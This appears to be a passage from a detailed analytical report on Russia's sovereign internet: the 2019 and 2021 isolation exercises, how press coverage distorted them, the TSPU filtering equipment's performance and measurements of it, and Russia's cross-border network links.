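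Most likely, either a few energy facilities lost their foreign links in a controlled trial, or engineers simulated this on test benches and the press described the simulation as a real disconnection. The public statements do not show which happened, but Vedomosti's full interview or a document from one of the power companies might.

Even if these facilities had really been cut off from foreign networks, the test would have been limited, because the rest of Russia kept its foreign links. For example, a power company's accounting program might check its licence with a Russian reseller, whose server checks with a manufacturer in Germany. The program would work during the trial but fail if the whole country were disconnected.

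### Simulated attacks on mobile networks

The only figures to emerge from the exercise concern mobile phones. According to a ministry presentation that Vedomosti obtained, a simulated intruder succeeded in 62.5% of attacks through the SS7 protocol and 50% of attacks through the Diameter protocol, The Moscow Times reported on 24 December.

SS7 and Diameter carry signalling, the messages mobile networks use to manage calls and subscribers. Before a call or text can reach a phone, the network has to find out which exchange is serving that phone and whether the subscriber's account is in order. It does this by querying databases, including those of foreign operators when the subscriber is travelling. 2G and 3G networks use SS7, which dates from the 1970s, according to *Diameter Research* (2017). In 4G networks, Diameter has taken over most of these tasks.

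SS7 is vulnerable because networks tend to accept the messages they receive as genuine. Its designers expected only a small circle of telephone companies to have access and did not make security a priority. An intruder who gets into the signalling network can falsely report that a subscriber has just arrived in the intruder's own network. The subscriber's operator then updates its records and sends that person's texts to the intruder, including any login codes from a bank. Other messages can reveal which mast a phone is using. *Diameter Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes intercepting texts and eavesdropping on SS7 networks as quite easy. Diameter is newer but also has flaws that allow eavesdropping, tracking and fraud.

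The published percentages come without the number of attacks. Because 62.5% is exactly five out of eight, the team may have tried as few as eight attacks through SS7. If the numbers were that small, the gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two protocols could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether the targets were live networks or copies.

More importantly, the figures measure how well mobile networks resist intruders, which has little bearing on whether the Runet can run alone. An operator that repelled every one of these attacks could still see half its customers' apps fail in isolation because they depend on servers abroad, while one with unprotected signalling might carry domestic traffic for months without trouble. Withdrawing the BGP routes to foreign websites would also not necessarily shut out foreign intruders, because signalling between operators often travels over private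 links. Cutting the signalling links would shut them out, but it would also end roaming for Russians abroad and for visitors to Russia.

The Moscow Times reported that over half of the simulated attacks had penetrated "Russia's cyber defenses", which is too broad a description for a test of two signalling protocols. Even so, the result is consistent with Sokolov's claim of readiness only if "ready" meant that agencies and operators knew how to respond once an attack had happened. Sokolov did tell reporters about the work on intercepting texts, according to the Daily Star's *Russia tests ‘sovereign’ internet amid fears of online isolation*, a story from the French news agency AFP, but he left out the success rates in the remarks quoted there.

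### The airline failure of 23 December

On the last day of the exercise, computer systems failed at several Russian airlines. According to JAMnews, passenger check-in, baggage registration, reservations and ticket sales stopped working at airports in different parts of the country, and staff had to check in passengers and bags by hand. JAMnews stated as fact that the exercise had caused the failure.

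If true, this would be the most important fact about the exercise, because it would mean the participants had disrupted live networks and unexpectedly broken something. But JAMnews gave no evidence beyond the shared date. It quoted no airline, airport or booking company on the cause and did not explain how work on test benches could affect a check-in desk.

Simultaneous failures at several airlines suggest a fault in a system that they share. Russian carriers rely on a small number of booking systems, which can fail for ordinary technical reasons without government involvement. Sirena-Travel, which supplies one of them, told customers that its services had malfunctioned for just over two hours on the morning of 28 July 2017 because of routine hardware replacement. The Leonardo booking system later failed and disrupted check-in for passengers of Aeroflot, the largest Russian airline. TASS's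 *FACTBOX* reports that the state corporation Rostec traced that failure to network infrastructure at the provider, Sirena-Travel. Neither incident explains what happened in 2019.

Other details suggest that the exercise was not the cause. Sokolov spoke of transport as a sector for future exercises, so airlines probably did not take part in the December one. A loss of foreign connections would also have disrupted hotels, shops and ordinary users, since they depend on foreign servers too.

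Engineers may have changed a route or a filter for the exercise and cut the booking system off from something it needed. An explanation from the company that ran the system, with the time and nature of the fault, would settle this. Without one, only its timing links the failure to the exercise, and it should not count as evidence that Russia isolated its network.

### Klimarev's objection

Mikhail Klimarev, director of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian non-profit, dismissed the exercise as "just an imitation", mainly arguing that the law required the authorities to announce their plan in advance and that they had not done so. He imagined incompetent people gathering to discuss things they did not understand, and predicted that they would end up drunk.

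He was partly right about the announcement. The ministry gave notice on 19 December, four days before the final day, but if UNIAN's dates are correct, the energy work had already taken place on 16 and 17 December. The notice also gave the public very little information about what the participants would do.

His picture of a room full of ignorant officials is harder to reconcile with the signalling results, which suggest that at least this part of the exercise involved real technical work. Someone had to know how SS7 and Diameter work to attack them, and a ceremonial exercise meant only to make officials look competent is unlikely to have produced a presentation showing that half or more of the attacks succeeded.

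On the question of isolation, though, "imitation" is close to the ministry's own account. The ministry had said it would use selected segments and test benches, and it denied that the government was preparing to isolate the Runet. Officials do not appear to have answered Klimarev directly. The closest to a reply was Sokolov's statement that everyone was ready, which gave no details an outsider could check.

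The authorities called off the 2020 exercise, according to the South African technology site TechCentral, so the next reported test came in the summer of 2021. A second annual exercise might have shown whether they meant to move from test benches to live networks.

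## What leaked documents and unnamed sources said of the 2021 test

The authorities called off the 2020 exercise because of the pandemic, according to Reuters' *Russia disconnected from global internet in tests* (2021). That explanation is plausible whether they had planned a discussion exercise or a live test. The discussion would have gathered people from many organisations in the same rooms, and the test could have broken the network while much of the country was working and studying from home.

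The next exercise ran from 15 June to 15 July 2021. Almost everything known about it comes from one article that the Russian business news outlet RBC published on 21 July. Other outlets mostly summarised that article, so their reports provide little independent confirmation.

### RBC's documents and sources

RBC obtained documents from an information security working group at Digital Economy, a non-profit through which large Russian companies deal with the government on technology policy. The documents gave the dates of the exercise and a deadline of 31 August for the final results. ForkLog's *Media*, a summary on a cryptocurrency news site, lists the participating operators as Rostelecom, TransTelecom, ER-Telecom and the four big mobile companies. Toulas (2021), in *Russia Says Real-World Tests for “Sovereign Internet” Went Well*, adds that the digital ministry and Roskomnadzor also took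 part, and that members of the working group would not comment.

These operators carry much of Russia's traffic, so together they could have run a serious test. But "taking part" might have meant only attending a few meetings.

RBC also quoted unnamed sources. The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Successfully Disconnected’ From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021) distinguishes three. One, from the telecoms industry, said the exercise "tested the capabilities of physically disconnecting the Russian section of the internet". A second said it was meant to show whether the Runet could work despite "external distortions, blockages and other threats". A third said the official results were not ready but the tests were "provisionally recognized as successful". Reuters attributes the second and third statements to a single source in the working group, so RBC may have had only two sources.

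The industry source and the working-group source described different tests. Testing whether Russia can disconnect itself means checking whether an order reaches everyone who owns a cross-border line and whether they can carry it out. Testing whether the Runet can withstand interference means checking what happens after a cut, including one that somebody else makes. Engineers can work on either problem without cutting off any users, by sending the order and stopping before the last step, or by isolating a copy of the network in a laboratory. Both sources may have been right, since a month is long enough for several kinds of work, and someone at an operator would probably have seen a different part of it from someone in the working group.

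The documents are good evidence for the dates, which the organisers needed to write down. Nothing in the coverage reliably shows that the test succeeded, because the final assessment did not exist yet and the person who gave the provisional one apparently belonged to a group with a stake in the result.

Officials confirmed the exercise but did not confirm any disconnection. Dmitry Peskov, the president's spokesman, told reporters that the Kremlin knew of the tests, that they were timely and that Russia had to be ready for anything. Roskomnadzor said the tests were meant to improve the integrity, stability and security of the infrastructure, and added that it had been using the same equipment to slow down Twitter since March. According to ForkLog's summary, the regulator neither confirmed nor denied RBC's information. Both accounts could be true if Roskomnadzor described the tests' purpose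 but avoided saying whether there had been a disconnection.

The head of Roskomnadzor, Andrei Lipov, later said that every exercise under the law had succeeded and that the network was ready for "any external influence", according to ForkLog's *Roskomnadzor reports successful exercises under the sovereign Runet law*. His statement is as vague as Sokolov's verdict on the December 2019 exercise.

### From "possibility" to "disconnected"

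The story began to change within hours, while it was still in the Russian press. A reader of the technology forum Slashdot posted an English translation of RBC's opening lines, which said the exercise tested "the possibility of working in conditions of the physical disconnection" of the Russian segment. At 11:06 on 21 July, the state news agency TASS sent out a one-sentence bulletin saying the exercise tested "the possibility of physically disconnecting the Runet". The Russian Reader (2021), a translation blog, preserved the bulletin in Russian and English. If the forum translation is accurate, TASS had dropped the words about working, so its bulletin described a test of carrying out a disconnection rather than operating during one.

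The next day Reuters, citing RBC, wrote that Russia "managed to disconnect". It cautioned that it was not clear how long the disconnection had lasted, which assumed there had been one. The Moscow Times put "successfully disconnected" in quotation marks in its headline, although none of the sources it quoted used that phrase. TechCentral republished the Reuters story and left RBC out of the headline, so the disconnection read as an established fact.

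On 23 July, bne IntelliNews' *Russia temporarily disconnects from the World Wide Web* (2021) added the word "temporarily" without giving a source for it. Further down, it still says that the results needed analysis. Business Insider's *Russia disconnected itself from the rest of the internet* (2021) did say that it could not verify the report.

Journalists had made a similar mistake in December 2019, but that time the ministry had published a statement about test benches and selected segments, so readers could check the headlines against it. Officials released no comparable description in 2021, which made the story harder to correct.

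### Could Russia have hidden a disconnection?

Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, responded to the headlines in a Slate article, *Russia's Nonsensical, Impossible Quest to Create Its Own Domestic Internet*. She argued that people would notice if a country cut itself off, because those inside would lose foreign services and those outside would stop receiving its traffic. Hardly anyone had noticed anything in June or July, so she concluded that Russia could not have been disconnected for any prolonged period.

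She also looked at data from Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), an academic monitoring system that combines BGP records, replies to probes, and unsolicited traffic, such as the stray packets that infected computers send to random addresses. She found few signs of a disconnection between 15 June and 15 July, apart from a fall in unsolicited traffic from Russia around 5 July.

Her argument against a long national cut is convincing. But she concludes, without mentioning duration, that whatever Russia did that summer, "it did not physically disconnect from the global internet". Whether that is justified depends on how short a cut the monitors could have detected.

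BGP collectors are the most sensitive instrument for detecting a disconnection, but only if it changes routes. If operators had physically unplugged their cross-border lines, their routers would have lost their connections to neighbouring routers abroad, and the public archives would have recorded thousands of route changes, even if the lines came back within about a minute. The "physical" disconnection in the headlines would therefore have been the hardest kind to hide. If equipment had silently dropped the packets instead, BGP might have shown nothing, as Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found in Iran.

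Probes can detect dropped packets, but a round of probing takes time. IODA probes 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes, according to Aceto and colleagues. If the probes are spread evenly over the ten minutes, a 30-second national cut would coincide with probes to about one Russian block in 20. Those blocks would respond to the next probes, so the cut would be easy to mistake for noise. A five-minute cut would coincide with probes to about half the blocks.

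| Length of the cut | One operator | All operators |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Looks like an ordinary fault, if anyone notices | A burst of route changes if operators unplug lines, almost nothing if equipment drops packets |
| Several minutes | A dip in that operator's figures, which could pass for maintenance at night | A clear fall in probe replies and traffic, and complaints from users |
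| Several hours | Obvious in that operator's figures and to its customers | Obvious to everyone |

Monitoring systems also miss events. *IODA* (2024), APNIC's introduction to the IODA monitoring system, explains that outages can go unnoticed because the people affected have no connection to report them with. *Gaps in the Record* (2026) compared IODA's records with reports of nationwide, full-network shutdowns collected by campaigners. The campaigners listed 30 countries with such shutdowns in 2021, and only 18 had a matching event in IODA.

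A gap in IODA's records is therefore weaker evidence than Wolff's article implies. Still, Russia's isolation would have been unusually hard to miss, because millions of Russians could have complained about it on domestic social networks while it was happening. Monitors were also detecting fairly short shutdowns elsewhere that month. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists a three-hour national shutdown in another country on 20 June 2021.

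A few seconds of nationwide isolation could have gone unnoticed, especially at night and without route changes. But a cut that short would have tested only the mechanism for disconnecting. It would have revealed very little about whether the Runet could run alone, because most users would just have reloaded the page. To find that out, as the working-group source said they wanted to, the participants would have needed a cut long enough for outsiders to see, or a test away from the public network.

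Wolff was less convincing when she called the Russian goal "nonsensical". She took it to be independence from the world's infrastructure while keeping access to foreign sites, which no country can have while it is disconnected. The officials who promoted the law described a backup in case the foreign links failed. Such a backup may be difficult to achieve and may also serve censorship, but it is not contradictory. Wolff also wrote that Russia had "announced" its success, when the news had come from a leak.

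### Measurements from the test weeks

Few measurements from those weeks are very direct. The routing mailing list of RIPE, the forum for European network operators, archives a weekly count of the networks and prefixes visible from a router in Japan. One of the counts made during the exercise, at 9 p.m. Moscow time on Friday 9 July, showed 28,002 autonomous systems announcing addresses from RIPE's region, which covers Europe, the Middle East and Russia. A week later, after the exercise, the figure was 28,005.

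Russia accounts for more than 5,000 of the region's networks, so a general withdrawal of Russian routes would have removed a large part of that total. The Russian networks were therefore still announcing their routes at that moment on 9 July. Rostelecom's count was 2,913 prefixes in each of the next three reports, which came after the exercise and are useful only as a baseline. A weekly snapshot cannot show a cut that starts and ends between two counts, or one made by dropping packets rather than withdrawing routes.

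Network engineers discussed the disconnection on 28 July on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American network operators' group. Bush (2021), in *russian prefixes*, asked whether it had been visible in the public BGP collectors, and nobody reported any trace of it. Morrow (2021) thought it odd that none of the companies that usually analyse such events had published anything, and wondered whether Russia had blocked access without withdrawing its routes.

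In the most useful reply, an engineer whose company ran a network in Russia wrote that the network's traffic and the number of prefixes visible from it had stayed at normal levels (Snarskii, 2021). This is better evidence than the Japanese count, because a fall in traffic would also have revealed dropped packets. It comes from a single network, though, and operators' traffic graphs often average over several minutes, which would smooth out a very short cut. Snarskii guessed that someone had removed the foreign routes in a laboratory and checked whether Russian search engines, mail and social networks still worked.

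The dip in unsolicited traffic around 5 July remains unexplained. A national disconnection would also have stopped the replies to IODA's probes, and Wolff mentions no such drop. The dip could also have occurred because a group of infected computers stopped sending traffic or because the monitor was faulty. A faulty monitor would probably show a dip for other countries too, so comparing their figures would help. The start time might be another clue, since Bischof reports in *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages* that shutdowns are significantly more likely than accidental outages to begin exactly on the hour.

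Other kinds of test would not have shown up in any of these records. Prospect's *Can Russia really disconnect from the rest of the digital world?* (2022) suggests that Russia may have sent its DNS queries to domestic servers. As long as those servers held accurate addresses for foreign sites, neither users nor the monitors would have noticed.

Fedoryshchenko (2021), another engineer in the NANOG discussion, suggested that the participants in the drills had used the TSPU to isolate only certain important networks. He thought journalists had "trivialized" the drills by imagining that someone would turn off the internet for every customer to see what happened. He also thought it would be sensible to use isolation if attackers found a serious bug in common software, so that operators could cut off important networks while they installed a fix. Someone else had earlier doubted that disconnecting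 Russia would stop attackers, since they could use a connection inside the country. They could, but isolation would still stop those who did not yet have one.

Fedoryshchenko's explanation fits the evidence slightly better than a pure laboratory test does, because it accounts for both the normal traffic and the industry source's talk of disconnection. But it is a guess by someone who does not claim to have taken part. Under either explanation, the exercise would belong at the second or third of the five levels, about the same as the December 2019 exercise. There is no good evidence that the authorities had moved on to isolating a live region by 2021.

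Epifanova, who had studied the law in detail, remained unconvinced despite the provisional success. In March 2022, eight months after RBC's article, she told Fortune (2022) that she did not believe Russia was ready to rely exclusively on its own domain name system. That system should have been fully running by the start of 2021.

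## How the filtering equipment performed in operators' networks

If Roskomnadzor tries to isolate the Runet by central command, it will probably use the TSPU. The exercises of 2019 and 2021 produced almost no public evidence from live networks. But the TSPU has handled customers' traffic since 2019, and operators, journalists and outside researchers have described what it did.

### Inside the box

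A TSPU is a device that sits in the path of an operator's traffic and performs deep packet inspection, examining the contents of packets as well as their addresses. *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022), a technical study of the system, reports that the Russian company RDP.RU makes the devices and that Roskomnadzor distributes them and tells operators where to put them. According to www1.ru (2026), a company in the Rostelecom group owns RDP.RU, so the state-owned operator has a stake in equipment that its competitors must install.

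Most web traffic is encrypted, so the TSPU can't read the page someone is loading. But a browser usually sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection, so that a server hosting many sites can respond for the right one. The TSPU checks this name against a list. Xue and colleagues found that it could also filter traffic by IP address or type of connection.

| What the TSPU detects | What it did in 2022 |
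|---|---|
| The name of a listed site | Usually turned the site's reply into a message that ends the connection. For a few sites, it let five to eight more packets through and then dropped the rest |
| A listed address | Dropped packets sent to that address and broke off replies to connections that came from it |
| QUIC, a newer protocol for loading web pages | Dropped everything that followed |

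Packets have to pass through the TSPU, so it can drop or alter them. Much of China's national firewall works from a copy of the traffic, which gives it fewer ways to interfere. The TSPU also records which side opened each connection. It applies its blocking by name only to connections opened from inside Russia, so ordinary tests from abroad don't detect this blocking.

Roskomnadzor advised operators to install the TSPU close to their customers, whereas China filters mainly at large exchange points and near its borders. On the three home connections that Xue and colleagues tested, the first device was within three hops of the user (a hop is the step from one router to the next). Traffic between two people in Russia can therefore pass through a TSPU without going near the border.

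Operators house the filtering equipment but don't control it, according to Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026). Roskomnadzor sets the rules remotely. A device that can't keep up with traffic may switch to a bypass mode and let everything through unfiltered, according to Free Russia Forum's *Russia’s Ministry of Digital Development plans to expand the capacity* (2026), which summarises a report in the newspaper Kommersant. Customers then stay online and can reach blocked sites again. A device can also fail by holding up traffic it should pass. Customers then lose service, and the operator may need to use its narrow legal right to send traffic around the equipment.

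### The Urals pilot

Officials first tried the equipment on real customers in the Urals Federal District, which covers six regions. The Moscow Times' *Glitches Mar Russia's Internet Isolation Test*, citing RBC, reports that the equipment was installed in August and September 2019 and ran only for short periods in November. Later that month the internet providers sent reports to the communications ministry.

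Five providers described slow connections, poor signals or temporary outages, while at least three had no connection problems. One provider could not block Telegram, which a court had banned in 2018. The total number of participants is unknown, so these counts don't give a failure rate. The providers also had a reason to mention every fault, since the ministry was about to make the equipment compulsory everywhere.

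A source close to one participant told RBC that the pilot's main goal was to find and solve problems. The pilot was useful by that standard, but only weeks before the December exercise it showed that even brief use of the equipment could disrupt ordinary service.

The outages are more relevant to isolation than the failure to block Telegram. In 2018 Telegram escaped blocking by moving rapidly between addresses at large cloud companies, and Roskomnadzor blocked millions of addresses before it gave up. An isolation order wouldn't require chasing a service between addresses, because it would cover every foreign address at once. But an outage would defeat the purpose of isolation, which is to keep domestic traffic moving.

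Filtering of Telegram has become much more effective since then. In March 2026 nearly 80% of requests to Telegram's domains were failing, according to Kommersant figures in Meduza's *‘Wake up already’* (2026). The head of the Internet Protection Society estimated that one message in four was not arriving on the evening of 16 March. The first figure measures failed requests and the second measures undelivered messages, and an app may retry several times before a message gets through.

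### Twitter and the letters "t.co"

On 10 March 2021 Roskomnadzor announced that it was slowing down Twitter, which had not removed content that the regulator considered illegal. It said the measure applied to all mobile services and half of landline services.

Twitter uses the domain t.co for shortened links. The filtering rule slowed every site whose name contained those characters, including many unrelated ones such as reddit.com and microsoft.com. Roskomnadzor took more than 24 hours to narrow the rule to t.co itself. A second overly broad rule, which matched any name ending in "twitter.com", lasted longer.

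One badly written TSPU rule affected operators across the country at once, whereas earlier mistakes had been limited to individual operators, each of which ran its own filters.

Many government websites also went down on 10 March. Officials blamed a technical fault at Rostelecom, while commentators suspected the action against Twitter, according to Global Voices (2021). The "t.co" rule can't directly explain the outages, because names such as kremlin.ru don't contain that string. An overloaded or badly configured device could have caused them, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

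For *Throttling Twitter* (2021), Xue, Ramesh and colleagues began measuring the slowdown within hours. It affected seven of their eight connections inside Russia. On the eighth, they recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter, then replayed the recording between the other connections and a server at their university. The replay ran at only 130 to 150 kilobits per second, so the image would have taken more than 20 seconds to arrive.

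The researchers then inverted every bit in the recording, which made Twitter's name unreadable, and the slowdown disappeared. Neither replay used Twitter's servers, so something between the user and the university must have been reacting to the name. Comparing the packets sent and received showed that the equipment was discarding packets that exceeded the speed limit.

Volunteers also tested their own connections on a public website, which recorded 34,016 measurements from 401 Russian networks between 11 March and 19 May. The slowdown was widespread. On the researchers' own connections, it worked in much the same way across operators, as one would expect if a single body controlled the equipment. The researchers also found that it affected a Twitter domain supplying scripts that Twitter's site needed to work, contrary to the claim by the regulator, Roskomnadzor, that it was slowing only audio,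 video and images.

One operator, Obit, appears to have had serious trouble. On 19 March, the slowdown disappeared from the researchers' Obit connection for about two days. Kommersant reported that Obit had suffered outages and had stopped routing traffic through the TSPU to restore service. This is better evidence of harm than the story about the government websites, because an independent measurement matches the press account.

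The operation was still a success for Roskomnadzor. Twitter removed 91% of the material in question, and on 17 May the regulator lifted the slowdown on landlines but kept it on mobile networks.

### What researchers measured in 2022

Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues studied how reliably the TSPU worked and how widely it had spread. To test reliability, they used home connections with Rostelecom, ER-Telecom and Obit to send thousands of requests that should have triggered blocking. The equipment missed at most 0.27% of requests on Rostelecom and Obit for any type of blocking tested, and up to 2.19% on ER-Telecom.

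The difference arose because traffic from the Rostelecom and Obit connections passed through two devices, both of which had to fail before a request got through, while the researchers found only one device on the ER-Telecom path.

Researchers also tested 10,000 names that the authorities had recently added to the official register of banned sites. The TSPU blocked the same 9,655 names on all three networks. The operators' own filters blocked far fewer, 1,302 at Rostelecom and 3,943 at Obit. Central control therefore made filtering more complete and more uniform. The TSPU also blocked some sites that weren't on the register, so the register was no longer a complete list of what Russians could not open.

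OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) supports part of this account. OONI, a project that collects censorship measurements from volunteers, found that Russian providers began slowing Twitter on 26 February 2022 and had switched to blocking it by 4 March. Xue and colleagues recorded the same dates on their own connections.

To measure from abroad how far the equipment had spread, the researchers used a quirk in how the TSPU handles packets that arrive in pieces. It accepts a packet split into up to 45 pieces but discards a packet split into 46, whereas common systems have limits such as 24, 64 or 250. The researchers sent packets in 45 and 46 pieces to machines in Russia. If a machine answered only the 45-piece packet, a TSPU was probably on the path to it. When they tried the test on a million machines in the United States, only 0.7% behaved similarly.

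In April 2022, researchers tested 4,005,138 Russian endpoints, each a combination of an address and a port (a numbered channel for a particular service). They found signs of TSPU filtering equipment in front of 1,013,600 of them, or about 25%. These endpoints were spread over 650 networks, about 13% of those tested, and these networks tended to be the bigger ones. Of the 85 networks with at least 5,000 endpoints in the test, more than three quarters had some behind a TSPU.

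The true share of users behind the equipment was probably much higher than 25%. The test missed devices that handled only outgoing traffic. It also missed devices installed behind the equipment that lets many customers share one public address, which is where Roskomnadzor had recommended installing them. The researchers also found 6,871 separate links with a TSPU on them, which they considered a gross underestimate of the number of devices. Some small operators in the city of Tyumen appeared to have no devices of their own and to rely on those inside Rostelecom, their upstream provider, so one set of equipment can cover several companies.

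The filtering was aimed mainly at home users. Servers that the researchers rented in Russian data centres showed little or no sign of it. This matters for isolation because a bank's customers might be behind a TSPU while the bank's servers kept unfiltered connections abroad. The finding dates from 2022, and the authorities may have extended filtering to data centres since.

### Connections cut after 16 kilobytes

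The next large change came on 9 June 2025. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages for many sites and protects them from attack, noticed that Russian users could load only the first 16 kilobytes of anything it served, which is less than most modern pages need. Tremante and Starzak (2025), in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet*, named Rostelecom, Megafon, Vimpelcom, MTS and MGTS among the affected operators.

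To a user, the effect looks like a fault in the site, because the browser connects and the page starts to load but then stops. Mediazona, which had described the cut-off a week before Cloudflare did, reported in *The 16‑kilobyte curtain, confirmed. Cloudflare accuses Russia of throttling its traffic* (2025) that very simple services may still appear to work.

Cloudflare's servers in Russia were losing an unusual share of packets, browsers were reporting more broken connections, and many connections were failing just after data had begun to flow. Tremante and Starzak accepted that lost packets alone could have another cause, but the failures were clustering near 10 to 14 packets, about the number needed to carry 16 kilobytes. The same disruption affected users whose connections reached Cloudflare outside Russia, so the cause was probably in the Russian operators' networks, close to the users.

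Cloudflare has a commercial interest in blaming someone else when its customers' sites fail, but outside reports supported its account and described similar trouble at the hosting companies Hetzner, DigitalOcean and OVH. The cut-off also resembles one that Xue and colleagues saw three years earlier, when the TSPU let a few packets through for certain sites and then dropped the rest.

This kind of filtering is closer to isolation than the slowing of Twitter was, because it degrades access to whole foreign hosting companies and the thousands of unrelated sites they host. Some of those sites are Russian. If a shop in Kazan uses Cloudflare, local customers may be unable to load its pages.

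Filtering of foreign hosts has continued. *Под подозрением теперь адрес VPN-сервера* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian news site SecurityLab on 1 December 2026, reported signs of filtering on MTS when users contacted Hetzner, OVH, DigitalOcean and other providers. Three days earlier, the site had described researchers trying to work out whether a cut-off on MTS depended on the amount of data or the number of packets.

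### Running out of capacity

Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*, drawing on the digital ministry's plans, puts the filtering equipment's total capacity at 382 terabits per second in 2025, with 460 planned for 2026 and 954 for 2030. Average traffic on Russian networks was about 30 terabits per second in 2024, so on paper the equipment could handle more than twelve times the average load. Yet by March 2026 industry sources were saying that it was no longer coping.

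Several things could explain the gap. Capacity varies from place to place, and spare capacity in Moscow can't relieve an overloaded device in Novosibirsk. An average also hides the evening peak. A packet that passes through two devices uses capacity twice. Each new rule requires more processing, and Roskomnadzor has been adding rules against Telegram and hundreds of VPN services. Total capacity is therefore a poor guide to whether the filtering works on a given evening.

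On the night of 22 to 23 March 2026, many blocked sites suddenly opened, possibly because the filtering equipment was overloaded. One of Kommersant's sources said that new filtering rules had increased the load and that the equipment had gone into bypass mode. Roskomnadzor had denied an earlier Forbes report that its systems were overloaded.

On 3 April, customers of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, couldn't pay, withdraw cash or use the app, and customers of other large banks soon had similar trouble. The disruption lasted about two hours. According to www1.ru, two sources in the cybersecurity and telecoms industries told Forbes that the filters had failed under the accumulated rules and disrupted connections. Natalia Kasperskaya, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab, also blamed Roskomnadzor's campaign against VPNs, but officials reportedly told her that an internal failure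 at Sberbank was the cause, according to The Record.

The official explanation is plausible. The operator of the national payment system blamed a technical failure at one bank (The Moscow Times, 2026). Kommersant, as cited by The Kyiv Independent, also traced the trouble to Sberbank's payment services, but added that customers' use of VPNs may have made it worse. A fault at Sberbank, the biggest bank, could easily spread through the transfer system that all the banks share. Independent Russian outlets said that Roskomnadzor had demanded the removal of articles linking the outage to its blocking. This demand shows that the subject is sensitive, but it doesn't identify the cause.

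Later that month, bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* (2026) reported wider disruption to lawful banking, trade, government and health services, with Novosibirsk among the worst-hit regions. The article relied on Russian media reports that cited a specialist at an IT company, so its evidence is weaker than a measurement from inside a bank's network would be.

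If the unnamed sources are right, in March the devices let through traffic they should have blocked, and in April they blocked traffic they should have let through. This may be because a device switches to bypass only when it detects that it is overloaded.

The state is spending heavily to fix this. Roya Ensafi, who worked on both measurement studies, put the cost of each device at a few thousand dollars in the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019). The digital ministry later proposed spending nearly 60 billion roubles (about $660 million) on the system between 2025 and 2030, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2024).

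### How much Russia can control from one place

The TSPU now covers nearly 100% of Russian traffic, up from 80% in 2023, according to Rodeheffer's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. The digital ministry's plan, however, lists processing "up to 100%" of operators' traffic as a goal for the end of 2026. Both figures depend on official or industry claims, and researchers have published no study on the scale of the 2022 survey to check them against.

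Prosecutions of internet providers show that some traffic still bypasses the TSPU. Roskomnadzor's monitoring centre tests whether a blocked site, typically YouTube, opens on a provider's network without leaving a record on the TSPU. If it does, the provider can end up in court. Rodeheffer counts fines for 28 violations between October 2025 and March 2026, and Mediazona found that the provider lost in every case with a recorded verdict. The cases also show that the regulator can find gaps, although closing them may take a while.

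On an ordinary day, Roskomnadzor can probably intervene centrally in well over 80% of home and mobile traffic, without asking the operators to do anything. The 2025 cut-off affected several of the biggest operators in this way. The share is less certain for data centres and companies' private lines.

Isolating the country should take much less computing power than blocking a messaging app, because the TSPU could drop packets by address instead of examining their contents to recognise the app's traffic. Isolation might also not need the thousands of devices near users. The New Times (2025), citing Kommersant, reported in October that 88 TSPU were filtering traffic from abroad. If those devices cover every cross-border line, a single instruction to them could stop most foreign traffic. It is unclear whether they do, and in 2020 the authorities did not know where all the lines were.

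Isolation would be harder in other respects. The devices would need an accurate list of Russian addresses. Some Russian sites have foreign addresses because they use a company such as Cloudflare, and a rule that blocked all foreign addresses would cut them off from their customers. The "t.co" error slowed unrelated sites for a day. A similar error in a list of domestic addresses could disconnect a payment system, and engineers might have to find the mistake while their tools were failing.

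Leaks would also matter more during isolation than in ordinary blocking. A filter that misses 2% of requests lets a few people watch a banned video, but if isolation is meant to keep out an attacker, a single provider whose equipment has gone into bypass mode may be enough to let the attacker in.

Filtering also leaves most foreign connections in place, so Russian services could have depended on foreign servers throughout the years of filtering without anyone noticing.

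## Whether the Russian network could run on its own

To run its internet alone, Russia would have to close every foreign link and keep the services people rely on working afterwards. No public test has shown that it can do either on a national scale. But researchers have mapped many of the links and dependencies, and in 2022 foreign companies cut some of those links and withdrew some of the services Russia depended on, at very short notice.

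### How many links there are to close

Russia has about 5,000 autonomous systems. *How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacted the Internet Peering* (Chatzivasileiou, Kornilakis and colleagues, 2024) gives 5,180 for April 2021 and 5,057 for October 2023. The RIPE 90 update, *How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacted Internet Peering of the Conflicted Countries*, gives 5,025 for January 2025. Qrator's higher count for 2019 probably includes registered networks that were not in use.

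Most Russian networks reach other countries through a bigger Russian carrier. Blanutsa's *The effect of cross-border fibre-optic transitions on the information and communication connectivity* found that only 136 of 2,636 Russian networks received traffic from abroad in January 2017. That count looks too low, because the study also lists 257 Russian customers of RETN alone, a carrier it classes as foreign. The true number was probably at least several hundred.

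The cables crossing Russia's border are far fewer than the networks that use them. Blanutsa lists 40 main fibre crossings: twelve to Kazakhstan, five to Finland, four each to Ukraine and China, and the rest to ten other countries. The list leaves out minor and obsolete lines and sometimes counts parallel cables as one crossing, as it does for four lines with different operators on the Azerbaijani border. Another source that Blanutsa cites gives 89 crossings, and nobody has published an exact number.

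The business relationships that use these cables far outnumber the cables themselves. In April 2021, 3,333 foreign networks exchanged traffic directly with Russian ones, according to Chatzivasileiou and colleagues, and about 200 sold them transit. Ending these relationships one by one would be slow. But a Moscow network's traffic with fifty partners in Frankfurt may all travel over one cable through Smolensk, so equipment on that cable could stop it without anyone ending the fifty agreements. The 88 TSPU that reportedly filter foreign traffic do not necessarily correspond to the 89 crossings, because the two figures are about ten years apart and count different things.

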